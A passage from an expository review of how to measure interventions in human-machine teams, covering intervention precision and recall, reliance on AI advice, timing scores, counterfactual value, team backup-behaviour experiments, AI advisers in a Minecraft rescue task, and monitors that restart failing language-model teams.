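Suppose the drone takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong and repairable. With the losses used earlier for the rescuer, a warranted intervention recovers 80 points on average and a needless one loses 10. Each intervention also loses another 5 points, warranted or not. The table compares two interveners with someone who never steps in.

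| | Never steps in | Selective | Eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 0 | 60 | 400 |
| Warranted | 0 | 30 | 48 |
| Needless | 0 | 30 | 352 |
| Missed | 50 | 20 | 2 |
| Precision | undefined | 50% | 12% |
| Recall | 0% | 60% | 96% |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 95% | 65% |
| Points gained | 0 | 1,800 | −1,680 |

The selective intervener recovers 2,400 points, then loses 300 by overruling right actions and 300 by stepping in 60 times. The eager one recovers 3,840 points, but loses 3,520 by overruling right actions and 2,000 by stepping in. Judged by recall alone, the eager intervener looks far better, although its team would have scored 1,680 points more without any intervention.

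Precision has a direct link to the intervention threshold. If someone steps in n times, the gain is

n × [precision × (r·L + h) − (h + k)]

This is positive only if precision exceeds the earlier threshold, (h + k)/(r·L + h), which is about 17% with these losses. The eager intervener's precision is 12%, below the threshold.

A team that is thinking of intervening more often should look at the precision of the additional interventions, because average precision can stay above the threshold even when the additional interventions lose points. Suppose a third person steps in 160 times and is right 40 times. Her precision is 25% and she gains 1,200 points, so she does help. But she stepped in 100 more times than the selective intervener, and only 10 of those additional interventions were warranted. Together, the additional 100 lost 600 points.

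Measures that combine the two kinds of error in one number are even less useful. The share of correct decisions is 95% both for the selective intervener and for someone who never steps in, because most actions need no intervention. Guo and colleagues had this problem when they trained models to predict when a user would step in. A predictor that always predicted no intervention was right on 85.3% of steps, the same accuracy as their best trained model.

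They also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which gives needless and missed interventions equal weight. A very cautious intervener who steps in 20 times and is right 19 times has an F1 score of 0.54, almost the same as the selective one's 0.55. Yet the cautious one gains only 1,410 points, because she misses 11 more mistakes and each of those matters much more than a needless interruption. Precision and recall also treat all mistakes as equally serious, so they don't show whether someone catches the grave mistakes or only the trivial ones.

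All of these figures depend on who decides that an action was wrong. Guo and colleagues score a predictor as correct if it calls for help at a step where the user stepped in. This suits their aim of anticipating users, but it treats a user's needless interventions as correct answers and leaves out mistakes the user missed. To judge the intervener, someone else has to rate the acting member's actions, preferably without knowing where the intervener stepped in or how the search ended.

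### When the intervention is advice

A warning or recommendation helps only if the team member who is acting responds to it well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues argue that measuring either properly requires knowing what the person would have decided alone. Someone who agrees with correct advice may have recognised that it was correct, or may already have held the same opinion.

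They therefore have people decide, receive the advice, and then decide again. They set aside the cases in which the advice matched the first decision. Two ratios remain:

- AI reliance = cases in which she switches to correct advice / cases in which she was wrong at first and the advice was correct
- self-reliance = cases in which she keeps her own answer against incorrect advice / cases in which she was right at first and the advice was incorrect

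Suppose the rescuer judges whether each of 100 rooms is occupied or empty, with advice from software. Her first answer matches the software's for 60 rooms, and 55 of those answers are right. For 25 rooms, her first answer is wrong and the software's is right, and she switches in 15. For the other 15 rooms, her first answer is right and the software's is wrong, and she keeps hers in 12. Her AI reliance is 60% (15 of 25) and her self-reliance is 80% (12 of 15).

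If nobody had recorded her first answers, she would seem to have followed correct advice in 70 of 80 cases, or 88%, mostly because she already agreed with it. She would also seem to have rejected only 12 of 20 pieces of incorrect advice, or 60%, because she had already made five of the errors herself. Schemmer and colleagues think this also matters ethically. A doctor who misses a cancer because she abandoned the right diagnosis on software's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed it anyway.

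Alone, the rescuer would have been right about 70 rooms and the software about 80. Together they were right about 82. Perfect judgement of the advice would have produced 95, but that standard is too strict. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the team's result with the best anyone could achieve using the information in the person's own predictions, in the AI's recommendations, or in both. If the rescuer had no way to tell which disagreements the software was right about, her best policy would be to follow it every time and be right about 80 rooms. Her 82 suggests that she had some way to tell. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that if an AI system's errors are random, the person should always follow whichever of the two is better on average, and that judging case by case helps only if some errors form a pattern the person can recognise.

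The two ratios also don't measure how much was at stake in each room. Asking people for a first answer may make them more attached to it, and a study can check for this by showing some participants the advice straight away.

### Timing

An intervention can be warranted and still come too late. Guo and colleagues' Perfect Timing Score compares the step at which a model calls for help with the step at which the user stepped in. For each intervention by the user, the printed formula is

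PTS = σ(c − α·Σd²) / σ(1)

Here c is 1 if the model called for help at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise. Each d is how many steps before the user's intervention a false alarm occurred, and α, which sets the size of the penalty, is 0.2. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and dividing by σ(1), about 0.73, gives a perfect call a score of 1. If a task contains several interventions, its score is the average of their scores.

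The formula produces some odd results:

| What the model does | Score by the printed formula |
|---|---|
| Calls at the right step, with no false alarm | 1.00 |
| Calls at the right step after a false alarm one step earlier | 0.94 |
| Never calls | 0.68 |
| Calls one step late, and only then | 0.68 |
| Calls one step early, and only then | 0.62 |
| Calls at the right step after a false alarm three steps earlier | 0.42 |
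| Calls at the right step after a false alarm five steps earlier | 0.02 |

In the third row, c is 0 and there are no false alarms, so the score is σ(0)/σ(1) ≈ 0.68. In the sixth row, c is 1 and the penalty is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so the score is σ(−0.8)/σ(1) ≈ 0.42. Under this formula, a model scores higher if it stays silent than if it catches the problem after one false alarm three steps earlier.

In Guo and colleagues' published results, however, a predictor that never predicts an intervention scores 0, not the 0.68 that the printed formula gives, so their calculation must differ from that formula. They can't simply have scored each missed intervention as zero, because an untrained model that caught none of the users' interventions scores 0.017. Comparing a new system with the published scores would require the code that produced them.

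Even a corrected formula would treat the user's timing as ideal. People often step in only after a machine has been stuck for a while, so a model that detected the trouble sooner would lose points. The penalty also grows with the distance from the user's intervention, regardless of how much harm the false alarm did. When a drone is heading for a stairwell, a call five steps early may be the most useful one.

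A more direct measure is the time between the intervention and the last moment when someone could still have repaired the mistake. If the drone can turn back until second 12 and the rescuer acts at second 9, her margin is 3 seconds. A negative margin means she was too late. A bigger margin isn't always better, since waiting can give her more information. Finding the last moment usually takes a simulation or an expert's judgement. Many studies instead record response time, which needs a clear definition. Damacharla and colleagues define "intervention response time" in one place as the time a person takes to step in after a problem arises, and in another as the total time the machine spends responding to interventions.

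### The value of an intervention

None of these measures takes account of how much difference an intervention made. Its value does, and it is defined as

value = expected mission score after the intervener's action − expected mission score after the acting member's action

Both expectations start from the same situation, so one way to estimate them is to copy that situation into a simulator and simulate the rest of the search many times after each action. If sending the drone into the room averages 62 points and flying past averages 50, the intervention was worth 12 points. Averaging over many runs removes much of the luck that affects a single run.

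A learned value function is quicker once someone has trained it. This is a program that has learned from many attempts at a task to predict how well things will go from a given situation, or after a given action. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, trained one for each of three tasks in which people supervised a simulated robot arm. They rewarded the arm only for reaching its goal, and made the reward shrink by a constant factor γ with each step. A situation d steps from the goal is then worth γ to the power d, so they could convert a predicted value back into a number of steps. That gave them two measures:

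- suboptimality = steps to the goal after the chosen action / steps to the goal after the best action
- progress = (steps to the goal before the takeover − steps to the goal after it) / length of the takeover in steps

If the best action would leave the arm 20 steps from its goal and the person's action leaves it 30 steps away, the suboptimality is 1.5. If a takeover lasts 10 steps and brings the arm from 40 steps away to 34, the progress is 0.6. An expert's progress would be about 1, and progress is negative when a takeover leaves the arm farther from its goal.

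Neither measure compares the person's action with the robot action it replaced. An action with a suboptimality of 1.5 still helps if the robot's action would have left it 60 steps from the goal. The 30.1% of takeovers that lost ground in Teegavarapu and colleagues' data were not necessarily harmful, since the robot might have lost more. To find out whether a correction helped, a researcher has to subtract the value of the action the robot would have taken from the value of the person's action, as Teegavarapu and colleagues also did.

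The estimate depends on who is assumed to act next. Teegavarapu and colleagues' function predicts what will happen if a well-trained reference controller takes over. That controller could find its way out of a cluttered room, so the function would overestimate the value of entering the room for a drone that tends to get stuck there. Predictions are also least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which may be when people feel the need to step in.

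A reviewer also has to choose which facts to put into the simulation. If the reviewer now knows the room was empty, simulating an empty room will show that sending the drone in was a waste of time. Simulating a 20% chance that the room held survivors may show that it was a good decision. Both are legitimate, but the first measures how the intervention turned out and the second measures the rescuer's judgement.

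### The outcome nobody sees

Outside a simulator, a person either overrides a teammate or doesn't, and the log records only the outcome of that choice, not what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because someone's decision determines which outcomes enter the data. Similarly, a judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

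Comparing cases with and without an intervention can get even the direction of the effect wrong. In the 1,000-action example, the selective intervener's 60 interventions end with a total loss of 1,200 points, or 20 each: 600 from six mistakes that go unrepaired, 300 from needless interventions, and 300 from the act of stepping in. The 940 actions she left alone lose 2,000 points, or about 2 each. A reviewer who compared the averages would conclude that each intervention did about 18 points of harm. But without her, those 60 actions would have lost 3,000 points, or 50 each, so she saved an average of 30 points per intervention. The comparison is misleading because she chose cases that were already in trouble.

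Withholding some interventions at random removes this bias. Each time the rescuer decides to step in, a coin toss determines whether the software carries out her command or blocks it. Apart from the intervention, the two groups of cases then differ only by chance, so the difference between their average scores estimates its effect. In the example, the team would lose an average of 20 points when the software carried out her command and 50 when it blocked it.

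With 30 cases in each group, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) would be about 10 points, small enough to distinguish an effect of 30 points from zero. If the software blocked only one command in ten, the team would lose about 180 points instead of 900 over the 1,000 actions. But with only six blocked cases, the standard error would be about 21 points, so the team would need data from many more searches.

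Randomly blocking a rescuer's commands to a drone would be unethical when lives depend on them, but researchers can do it in training exercises or when little is at stake. They can also randomise something milder, such as whether her command is sent as a warning or an override. Even where random blocking is safe, it tests only the moments when she wanted to step in, so it can't find missed interventions. It also leaves out the effort of watching the drone, because she watches it whether or not her commands are blocked. Researchers could include that effort, and any change in how the drone or the rescuer behaves, by randomly assigning whole searches to have an intervener or not, but each search would then provide only one score.

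Replays reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. Engineers may be able to restore a web agent's session to the step before a person took over and let the agent continue alone. They should do this several times if the agent's behaviour varies. Replays work less well when others would have reacted to the change. For example, a traffic recording shows how other drivers responded to what the car actually did, so if the replayed car brakes later, the recorded drivers won't swerve to avoid it.

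Natural experiments use chance differences that nobody designed. Suppose a rota, rather than the difficulty of the building, decides which of two supervisors oversees a search. One steps in 60 times per 1,000 actions and the other 160 times, and searches under the second supervisor score 600 points lower per 1,000 actions. The extra 100 interventions then seem to lose an average of 6 points each. This assumes the supervisors differ only in how readily they step in. If the second is also a clumsier pilot, the 6 points include the effect of her flying. The result also applies only to the extra interventions, and the 60 that both supervisors would make may still help considerably.

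An automatic warning with a fixed trigger offers another way to measure whether intervening helped. If the warning sounds whenever the estimated probability of a mistake reaches 50%, cases at 49% and 51% should be nearly alike except for the warning, so comparing their outcomes gives an estimate of its effect. The estimate is informative only for cases near the trigger.

In a simulation, researchers can vary the amount of help directly. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave a fleet of 100 simulated robots 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 supervisors and left everything else the same. The supervisors were trained programs standing in for people, and they could steer a robot or reset one that had failed. In two walking tasks, the robots succeeded more often with more supervisors, but there was little difference between 25 and 50. In a task that involved turning a cube in a robotic hand,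 having more than five supervisors made little visible difference. Performance levelled off but did not fall. This is only a weak test of the inverted U, because the program that assigned supervisors never sent one to a robot that it rated as needing no help.

### What the help costs

While the rescuer flies the drone, she isn't doing her own work. A mission score that covers only the drone's rooms won't include this loss. The most reliable remedy is to score the whole team and report her own task separately, so that readers can see where the gain or loss arose.

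A person's workload is harder to measure. Researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate the demands of a task, but people differ in how they rate themselves. Measurements of the eyes, heart and brain can distinguish heavy from light workloads, though Damacharla and colleagues found no consistent relation between these measurements and how efficiently people worked.

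They also recommend robot attention demand, which estimates how much of a person's time one robot takes up:

robot attention demand = interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect tolerance)

Interaction effort is the time an operator spends on a robot each time it needs attention. Neglect tolerance is how long the robot then works acceptably without her. A drone that needs 20 seconds of attention and can then go 60 seconds without any has a demand of 0.25, because it takes up 20 of every 80 seconds. The inverse of demand, called fan-out, suggests that she could supervise four such drones. In practice she may manage fewer, because two drones may need her at the same moment. A lower standard for acceptable work also makes the same drone look more independent.

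Hoque and colleagues combine benefit and cost in one number, the return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

M is the number of people, N is the number of robots, and the reward in their experiments is 1 for each completed task. They measure human time in hundreds of time steps and add 1 to it to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose 10 people help 100 robots for 400 units of time and the robots complete 800 tasks. The return is 0.1 × 800/401, or about 0.20. With 50 people, 2,500 units of time and 900 completed tasks, it is about 0.18.

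A team that maximised this ratio would choose 10 people and give up 100 tasks. That may be sensible in a warehouse, but not if each task is a rescue. Hoque and colleagues found the same conflict in their simulations, where the return was highest with 10 supervisors although more supervisors brought more successes. The ratio can also be high when people neglect the robots. If nobody helps and the robots complete only five tasks, the return is 0.1 × 5/1 = 0.5, more than twice that of the team that completed 800. Hoque and colleagues saw erratic values early in some runs, when the robots had asked for very little help.

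Another problem is that the factor M/N doubles the return when two people share the work that one person did before, although total human time and the number of tasks the robots complete haven't changed. The ratio therefore reflects the burden on each person rather than total labour. It also counts only the time spent helping, so it leaves out the time a supervisor spends waiting for a call.

Idle time shows some of what the ratio leaves out. Hoque and colleagues recorded how long failed robots waited for someone to reset them. With a single supervisor, the waits were very long because robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them. When each takeover had to last a great many steps, other robots also stood idle and the fleet completed fewer tasks, however well the supervisors steered.

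Help can also change how well the acting member works later. The simplest check is to compare its unaided performance before and after a period of intervention. A decline suggests dependence, and an improvement suggests that it learned from the corrections. Hoque and colleagues ran a version of this test. After training, their robots worked for another 10,000 steps without anyone steering them, although supervisors still reset the ones that failed. In the test with a walking humanoid, robots trained only on recorded demonstrations completed no tasks, while those that had also received help under the researchers' own method completed 771 on average.

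In the cube task, testing the robots without help changed the ranking. The researchers' method produced the most successes during training, but in the test its robots completed about 6,030 tasks, compared with about 7,360 for robots that had received help at random moments. Anyone who measured only successes during training would have chosen the method that left the robots less able to work alone. For a person whom a machine often overrules, the equivalent test would be a practice session with the machine switched off.

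### A set of measures to report together

Because each measure can look good while the team does badly, a report on interventions needs several of them. A reasonable minimum is the following:

| What to report | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The number of warnings, blocks, corrections and takeovers per 1,000 actions, and how many takeovers ended in a handback | A rate of 6% could mean 60 brief warnings or 60 long takeovers |
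| Warranted, needless and missed interventions, and who judged them | Readers can work out precision and recall, and apply their own losses to them |
| The margin before the last moment at which repair was possible | An intervener may recognise every mistake but act too late to repair it |
| For advice, the first decision, the advice and the final decision | Without the first decision, agreement looks like reliance |
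| The effect on the whole team's mission score, its standard error, and how the researchers estimated the missing branch | This is the only figure that answers whether the interventions helped |
| The intervener's time, and the results of her own tasks | The drone's results may improve because she has abandoned her own work |
| The acting member's later performance without help | Frequent help may raise today's score and leave a weaker teammate |

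The figures for grave and minor mistakes should be separate where the data allow. An intervener who catches 49 of 50 mistakes has a recall of 98%, even if the one she misses is a grave mistake about a room with two people in it.

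## Experiments on teams: when help and advice raise or lower the score

In an experiment, researchers can give different teams the same task, change one thing and compare the scores. This makes it easier to separate the effect of an intervention from the effect of the trouble that prompted it. The earliest of these experiments used all-human teams whose members helped with one another's work. Later ones added a software adviser, and some used teams made up entirely of software.

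### Helping a teammate who has too much to do

Much of the research on people uses one computer game, a simplified version of a command simulation developed for the US Department of Defense. Four students at separate computers each guard a quarter of a restricted airspace. Enemy and friendly forces cross the map as radar tracks. The team loses points for every second an enemy track stays in the restricted area and for disabling a friendly track. Members can also disable enemy tracks in a teammate's quarter, so researchers can count acts of help instead of asking people how helpful they were.

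In *Backing Up Behaviors in Teams*, Porter, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2003) defined a legitimate need for help as an objective situation that calls for assistance and has causes outside the member's control. In the game, a member has such a need when the demands on her exceed her resources. A heavy workload alone is not enough, because she may have the equipment to deal with it. Teams gave more help when the need was legitimate, and among teams with an overloaded member, those that gave more help performed better.

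Decision theory predicts this. An overloaded member is more likely to let an enemy through, which raises p, and her teammates have time to spare, which lowers k. But the result is little evidence about teams in which everyone is busy.

### What the helpers leave undone

Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues, in *Harmful Help* (2008), tested that case with 272 students in 68 teams. Each team played for 30 minutes and faced 144 tracks. In teams with an even workload, each member had 36 tracks. In teams with an uneven workload, one member had 72 and the other three had 24 each. Track types and arrival times were the same in both conditions. To vary the workload, the researchers mirrored the paths of some tracks so that they entered a different quarter.

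The researchers picked one member of each team to receive help, choosing the overloaded member in uneven teams. They counted an act of help whenever a teammate cleared an enemy track from the recipient's quarter, and neglect whenever one of the other three missed an enemy track in their own quarter. With workload held constant, the helpers' neglect went with lower scores (standardised coefficient −0.51) and the recipient's completed work went with higher scores (0.34). The average score was about 40,100. Each track the helpers missed went with a score about 290 points lower, and each extra track the recipient disabled went with a score about 125 points higher.

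The relation between help and neglect depended on how evenly the workload was divided. The published coefficients imply roughly one more missed track for each act of help in even teams, and about a quarter of a track in uneven teams, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Barnes and colleagues conclude that helping a teammate does most harm to the helpers' own work when everyone is equally busy.

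The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Across all 68 teams, the correlation between help and neglect was −0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Teams that helped more therefore tended to neglect less, yet the paper presents this figure as support for the prediction that they would neglect more. This is partly because the three helpers had 72 tracks of their own in uneven teams and 108 in even ones, so helpers in uneven teams had fewer to miss. But even with workload held constant, the overall coefficient was slightly negative. The conclusion therefore rests on the contrast between even and uneven teams, and the published figures imply only about 2 recorded acts of help per even team, compared with about 21 per uneven team.

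The same data show that comparing teams by how much they intervene is misleading. Help had a correlation of −0.59 with the team's score, but uneven teams gave far more help and also scored about 4,500 points less than even ones. With workload held constant, the correlation shrinks to about −0.04. Help therefore made little noticeable difference to the score overall, perhaps because what the recipient gained roughly balanced what the helpers neglected.

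### Less work from the member who was helped

After a ten-minute break for planning, the same teams played a second round. Barnes and colleagues found that members who had received more help in the first round did less themselves in the second. Members who had received 12 more acts of help, about one standard deviation, disabled about 2.5 fewer tracks in the second round, when the average was 36. This estimate controls for how many tracks the member had disabled in the first round and for the workload in the second.

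The researchers also varied whether one teammate could see the recipient's tracks without sending anything to look. They expected this witness to support the recipient's requests for help, making it easier for the recipient to rely on others. Earlier help was associated with less work later when there was a witness, but made almost no difference when there wasn't. However, the published correlations imply that all of the 21 or so teams with a witness also had an uneven workload in the second round, so the uneven workload may explain the result instead.

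Barnes and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence and to social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort in a group. A simpler possibility is that teammates kept clearing the recipient's tracks in the second round, leaving fewer for the recipient to disable. The analysis doesn't account for help given in that round, so it can't distinguish a member who has stopped trying from one whose teammates disable the tracks first. A test in which the recipient had to work alone could distinguish them.

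### Watching helps more often than doing

Porter and colleagues compared helping and monitoring among 276 students, again in teams of four. About half of the 69 teams had an overloaded member, and each team played two rounds. The students could talk but couldn't see one another's screens.

Monitoring and helping teammates raised the score only when someone was overloaded. In teams with an overloaded member, monitoring was associated with better performance in both rounds, but help was only in the first. Porter and colleagues had proposed an explanation beforehand, which is that members become better at their own tasks with practice. Help then duplicates work that the recipient could do, and it still takes the helper away from her own work more than monitoring does.

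| | Someone is overloaded | Nobody is overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, first round | Better scores | No benefit found |
| Monitoring, second round | Better scores | No benefit found |
| Helping, first round | Better scores | No benefit found |
| Helping, second round | No benefit found | No benefit found |

In Social Science Space's interview *Team Performance* (2011), Porter recommends the findings especially to managers of new teams or teams whose membership keeps changing. He also suggests that training could improve members' decisions about when to help. The findings imply that a rescuer who works with the same drone every day should keep watching it but take over less as its performance improves.

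Researchers assigned the workloads at random in these experiments, but members chose how much to help or watch, and better teams may do more of both. In *Does backing up behavior explain the efficacy-performance relationship in teams?*, a study of 416 students in 104 teams, teams that were more confident of their abilities performed better, and differences in backup behaviour accounted for most of that link. Confidence may have led to more help and help to better scores, or skill may have raised all three without the help affecting the scores.

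### Artificial advisers in a collapsed building

Unlike a human helper, a machine adviser that only sends messages has no tasks of its own to neglect, but its messages can still distract busy people. The US defence research agency DARPA studied such advisers in its Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme. Arizona State University ran the experiment in the video game Minecraft, where teams of three searched a partly collapsed building for victims. Each team had a medic, an engineer who dealt with structural hazards, and a member with a sensor for finding people. Two members had to stand close to a critically injured victim to stabilise him.

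Each team completed two missions with one of six artificial advisers built by different research groups. The adviser could see what the players did and what was in their view, but not the hidden locations of victims. It could text one, two or all three players. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) examined 232 missions and 2,067 messages, about nine per mission.

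The same research group sorted the messages by content. The table gives the shares of four message types from *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023). The correlations come from that paper and from *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023). Each correlation is between a type's share of the messages in a team's second mission and the mission score.

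| Type of message | Example of the content | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A victim nearby is ready to be moved | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status | Three minutes are left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Guesses about what members think or need | A player seems to need help with a victim | 14.5% | −0.08 |
| Motivation | Praise, or encouragement to keep going | 30.2% | −0.24 |

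Teams scored higher when a larger share of their messages contained useful information, and lower when a larger share contained encouragement. Neither correlation is strong. The share of information messages (r = 0.32) accounts for about 10% of the variation in scores, and the share of encouragement messages (r = −0.24) accounts for about 6%. Information messages were also rare, making up 3.2% of the 2,067 messages, or about 67.

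Some of the encouragement was a nuisance. One team received the message "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes, and was praised for adapting its behaviour 11 times in the same mission. Seo and colleagues' earlier program deducts a penalty for each interruption, and a similar rule would have given this adviser a reason to stop much sooner.

### Why the messages may not have caused the scores

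The advisers chose what to send based on what they saw. One adviser often reminded players to mark rooms and victims on the shared map, and teams that received a larger share of these reminders placed fewer markers (r = −0.60). Bendell and colleagues write that the reminders led to less marking, but it is at least as likely that the adviser reminded teams because they were marking little. The result for encouragement could have the same explanation if advisers encouraged teams that were already doing badly.

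The number of messages that guessed at what players thought or needed had a correlation of −0.29 with the score, but their share of all messages had a correlation of only −0.08. An adviser may have sent many of these messages to a team because its members kept getting into difficulty. For example, an adviser would probably tell a rescuer that she seems to need help with a victim only if she appeared to be struggling with one.

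Shares are hard to interpret because they have to add up to 100%. If an adviser sends ten facts and ten messages of encouragement, each type makes up half of its messages. If it sends another twenty messages of encouragement, the share of facts falls to a quarter, although the team received the same number of facts. The positive result for information and the negative one for motivation may therefore be partly the same result. The advisers also differed in many other ways. Some sent no encouragement, so a low share of encouragement may just mean that the team had a better adviser.

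Bendell and colleagues analyzed each adviser separately, which removes that last problem but leaves very few teams. Their published significance levels imply that they had only about 14 of the second missions for each adviser. In a sample that small, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the correlations that reach significance are likely to be exaggerated. The researchers also tested many combinations of message and outcome without a stricter threshold for significance, and they warn that some of the positive findings may be false.

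These correlations also can't show whether having an adviser was better than having none, because they include only teams with an artificial adviser. They leave out the comparison teams, which had a human adviser. Researchers could test whether encouragement does harm by withholding half of the encouraging messages at random.

### A coach tested against no coach

In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised comparison. They developed the program they had earlier tested on simulated teams into a coach for people.

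Forty people each played two games four times with a robot teammate and marked where they were heading, then checked their answers in a replay. In one game, the person and the robot had to carry three heavy boxes to a truck together, and in the other they rescued seven flood victims. From recordings of these games, the program learned which actions are typical of someone heading for each destination.

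During a new game, the program estimates every member's intentions from their actions. Suppose a player on her way to box 1 would step left 80% of the time, and a player on her way to box 2 would do so 20% of the time. If both destinations are equally likely at first, one step to the left raises the probability of box 1 to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%.

As in the simulations, the program interrupted only if the expected gain from a better shared plan exceeded the penalty for interrupting plus a margin. In the box game, the penalty was one time step and the margin five, so the expected gain had to be more than six steps. In the flood game, the researchers set the penalty to zero and the margin to 0.1 victims, because a short delay mattered little if it helped to save someone. When the program intervened, it paused the game, circled its suggestion in red and waited for the player to click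 a button. The player could ignore the advice.

In the trial, 30 people played with the coach and 30 without it. The results, after deducting the penalty for each interruption, were as follows:

| | With the coach | Without the coach | Average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (150 minus the steps taken) | 90.8 | 78.6 | 3.9 |
| Flood (victims rescued, out of 7) | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

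The coached teams finished the box game about 12 steps sooner and rescued almost one more victim. Their box scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 8.4 instead of 21.7, which would fit with the coach mainly preventing bad failures. Players rated the coach 3.8 out of 5 in the box game and 3.3 in the flood game, and one complained that a suggestion had come too late to save several moves.

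Seo and colleagues report that chance alone would produce differences this large less than 0.1% of the time in the box game and less than 1% of the time in the flood game. They seem to have treated each group's 90 test games as independent, although each person played three. With one score per person (30 per group) and the same spread, the probabilities would be about 0.6% and 6%. The evidence from the box game is still good, but the flood result is less certain than it appears.

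The trial also didn't test the parts of the coach separately. The coach could see the robot from a distance and the players couldn't, so some of the benefit may have come from information that a simple map would have supplied. A third group that received the same suggestions at random moments would show how much the timing rule contributed. Each team was one person with one robot, so nobody had to persuade another person to change plans.

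### Speaking too early

The timing of advice is harder to judge in conversation, where there may be no score to predict. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, asked participants in a conversation when they would have welcomed a piece of information. The 89 participants held 35 typed conversations, in groups of two to four, about research or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards they wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as the price of a hotel. Each member then marked the best point in the conversation for a message and the range in which it would have been acceptable, or said it should not appear at all. Together they made 1,091 judgments of 384 messages.

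The researchers then gave the messages to 15 language models in 28 configurations. In the realistic version of the test, a model read the conversation one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to post the message. It couldn't take the decision back. In the easy version, it read the whole conversation first. The researchers also gave the realistic version to people who had not taken part in the conversations.

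| | Someone's ideal turn | Within someone's acceptable range | Too early for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| Outsiders, deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| Models, with the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | Rare |
| A turn chosen at random | 3.7% | 25.5% | Not reported |

Given the full conversation, the models identified where a message belonged. When they had to choose live, they posted it on average 27% of the way through, while participants preferred a point about halfway. Only 1% of the live messages came too late for everyone. Giving the models the next five turns in advance raised how often they found an ideal turn to only 22.4%.

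Part of this tendency follows from the task. A model that must answer after every turn has many chances to speak too soon and can't correct a mistake. If the best moment to speak is turn 26, a model with a 2.4% chance of wrongly answering yes at each earlier turn will speak too soon in almost half of cases. The same arithmetic applies to people, who were also early far more often than late.

The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons the models gave for speaking. Of these reasons, 92.8% were that the message was relevant to the current turn, and only 0.14% involved considering whether to wait. A message about hotel prices may be relevant as soon as someone mentions the trip, but more useful once the group has chosen a city. The models mostly compared speaking now with never speaking, as the rescuer would if she forgot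 that she could wait for the drone's camera.

The outsiders' advantage over the average model is uncertain. Their 23.7% comes from 192 placements, so chance alone could move it by about six percentage points either way. The best single configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning, did better than the outsiders, finding an ideal turn for 32.8% of the messages. These results don't show that people are generally better than machines at finding an ideal turn.

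The standard is also debatable. Participants marked the ideal turn in hindsight, and agreed unanimously for only 30% of the messages. They never experienced the interruptions, so the benchmark measures whether a model can predict what they would have preferred, not whether the message would have led to a better plan. A group might have chosen a cheaper city if someone had mentioned hotel prices earlier than anyone wanted.

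### Restarting a team of language models

When every member of a team is a program, researchers can erase a discussion that is going badly, which people would hardly accept. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) built a monitor that predicts whether a team of language models is about to fail. By "rogue" they mean a confused member that makes the others do worse, not a hostile one.

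In the main test, the team plays a detective game. One model has a description of the culprit and another has descriptions of ten suspects. They exchange questions and answers until the first model accuses a suspect, which ends the game. In another version, all members see the suspects, but each has different clues about the culprit. Any member can make the accusation, so one overconfident member can lose the game for everyone.

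A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. When a member is about to name a suspect, the monitor measures how spread out these probabilities are, using entropy. The entropy is about 0.47 bits if the model gives one suspect 90% and another 10%, and about 3.3 bits if it gives all ten suspects 10% each. The monitor combines entropy with two other measures of the distribution's shape and the number of turns so far. It has learned from completed games how these figures relate to winning, so it can estimate the team's chance of success at every turn.

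If the estimate falls below a threshold, the program starts the game again. With one restart, the share of games that ended with the right culprit rose by these amounts:

| Model | Two members with different roles | Members with equal roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 4.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.6 points | 7.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.3 points | 4.5 points |

Allowing a second restart raised the average gain from 9.0 to 11.8 points in the first version but added nothing in the second version. The largest gain at any difficulty level of the detective game was 17.4 points.

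A restart helps only if the monitor picks games that are less likely to succeed than a new one. Suppose a new game has a 60% chance of success. If the monitor restarts three games in ten, and those games had only a 30% chance left, the team wins 9 more games in every hundred. If it picked games at random, those games would on average have had about the same chance as a new game, so the team would gain nothing. Restarting a game that had a 90% chance would lower the chance of success by 30 points. The best threshold for restarting is therefore close to the success rate of a new game, or somewhat lower if it is important to limit extra turns.

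Barbi and colleagues also tried the monitor where a complete restart was impossible. In a fishing simulation called GovSim, the members share a stock of fish that doubles after each round, up to its original size, and collapses if they catch too much. The monitor couldn't put back fish already caught, so it could only return the members to their latest discussion and let them hold it again with no memory of the first attempt. The gains reached 20 points, but the test covered only 20 starting stocks.

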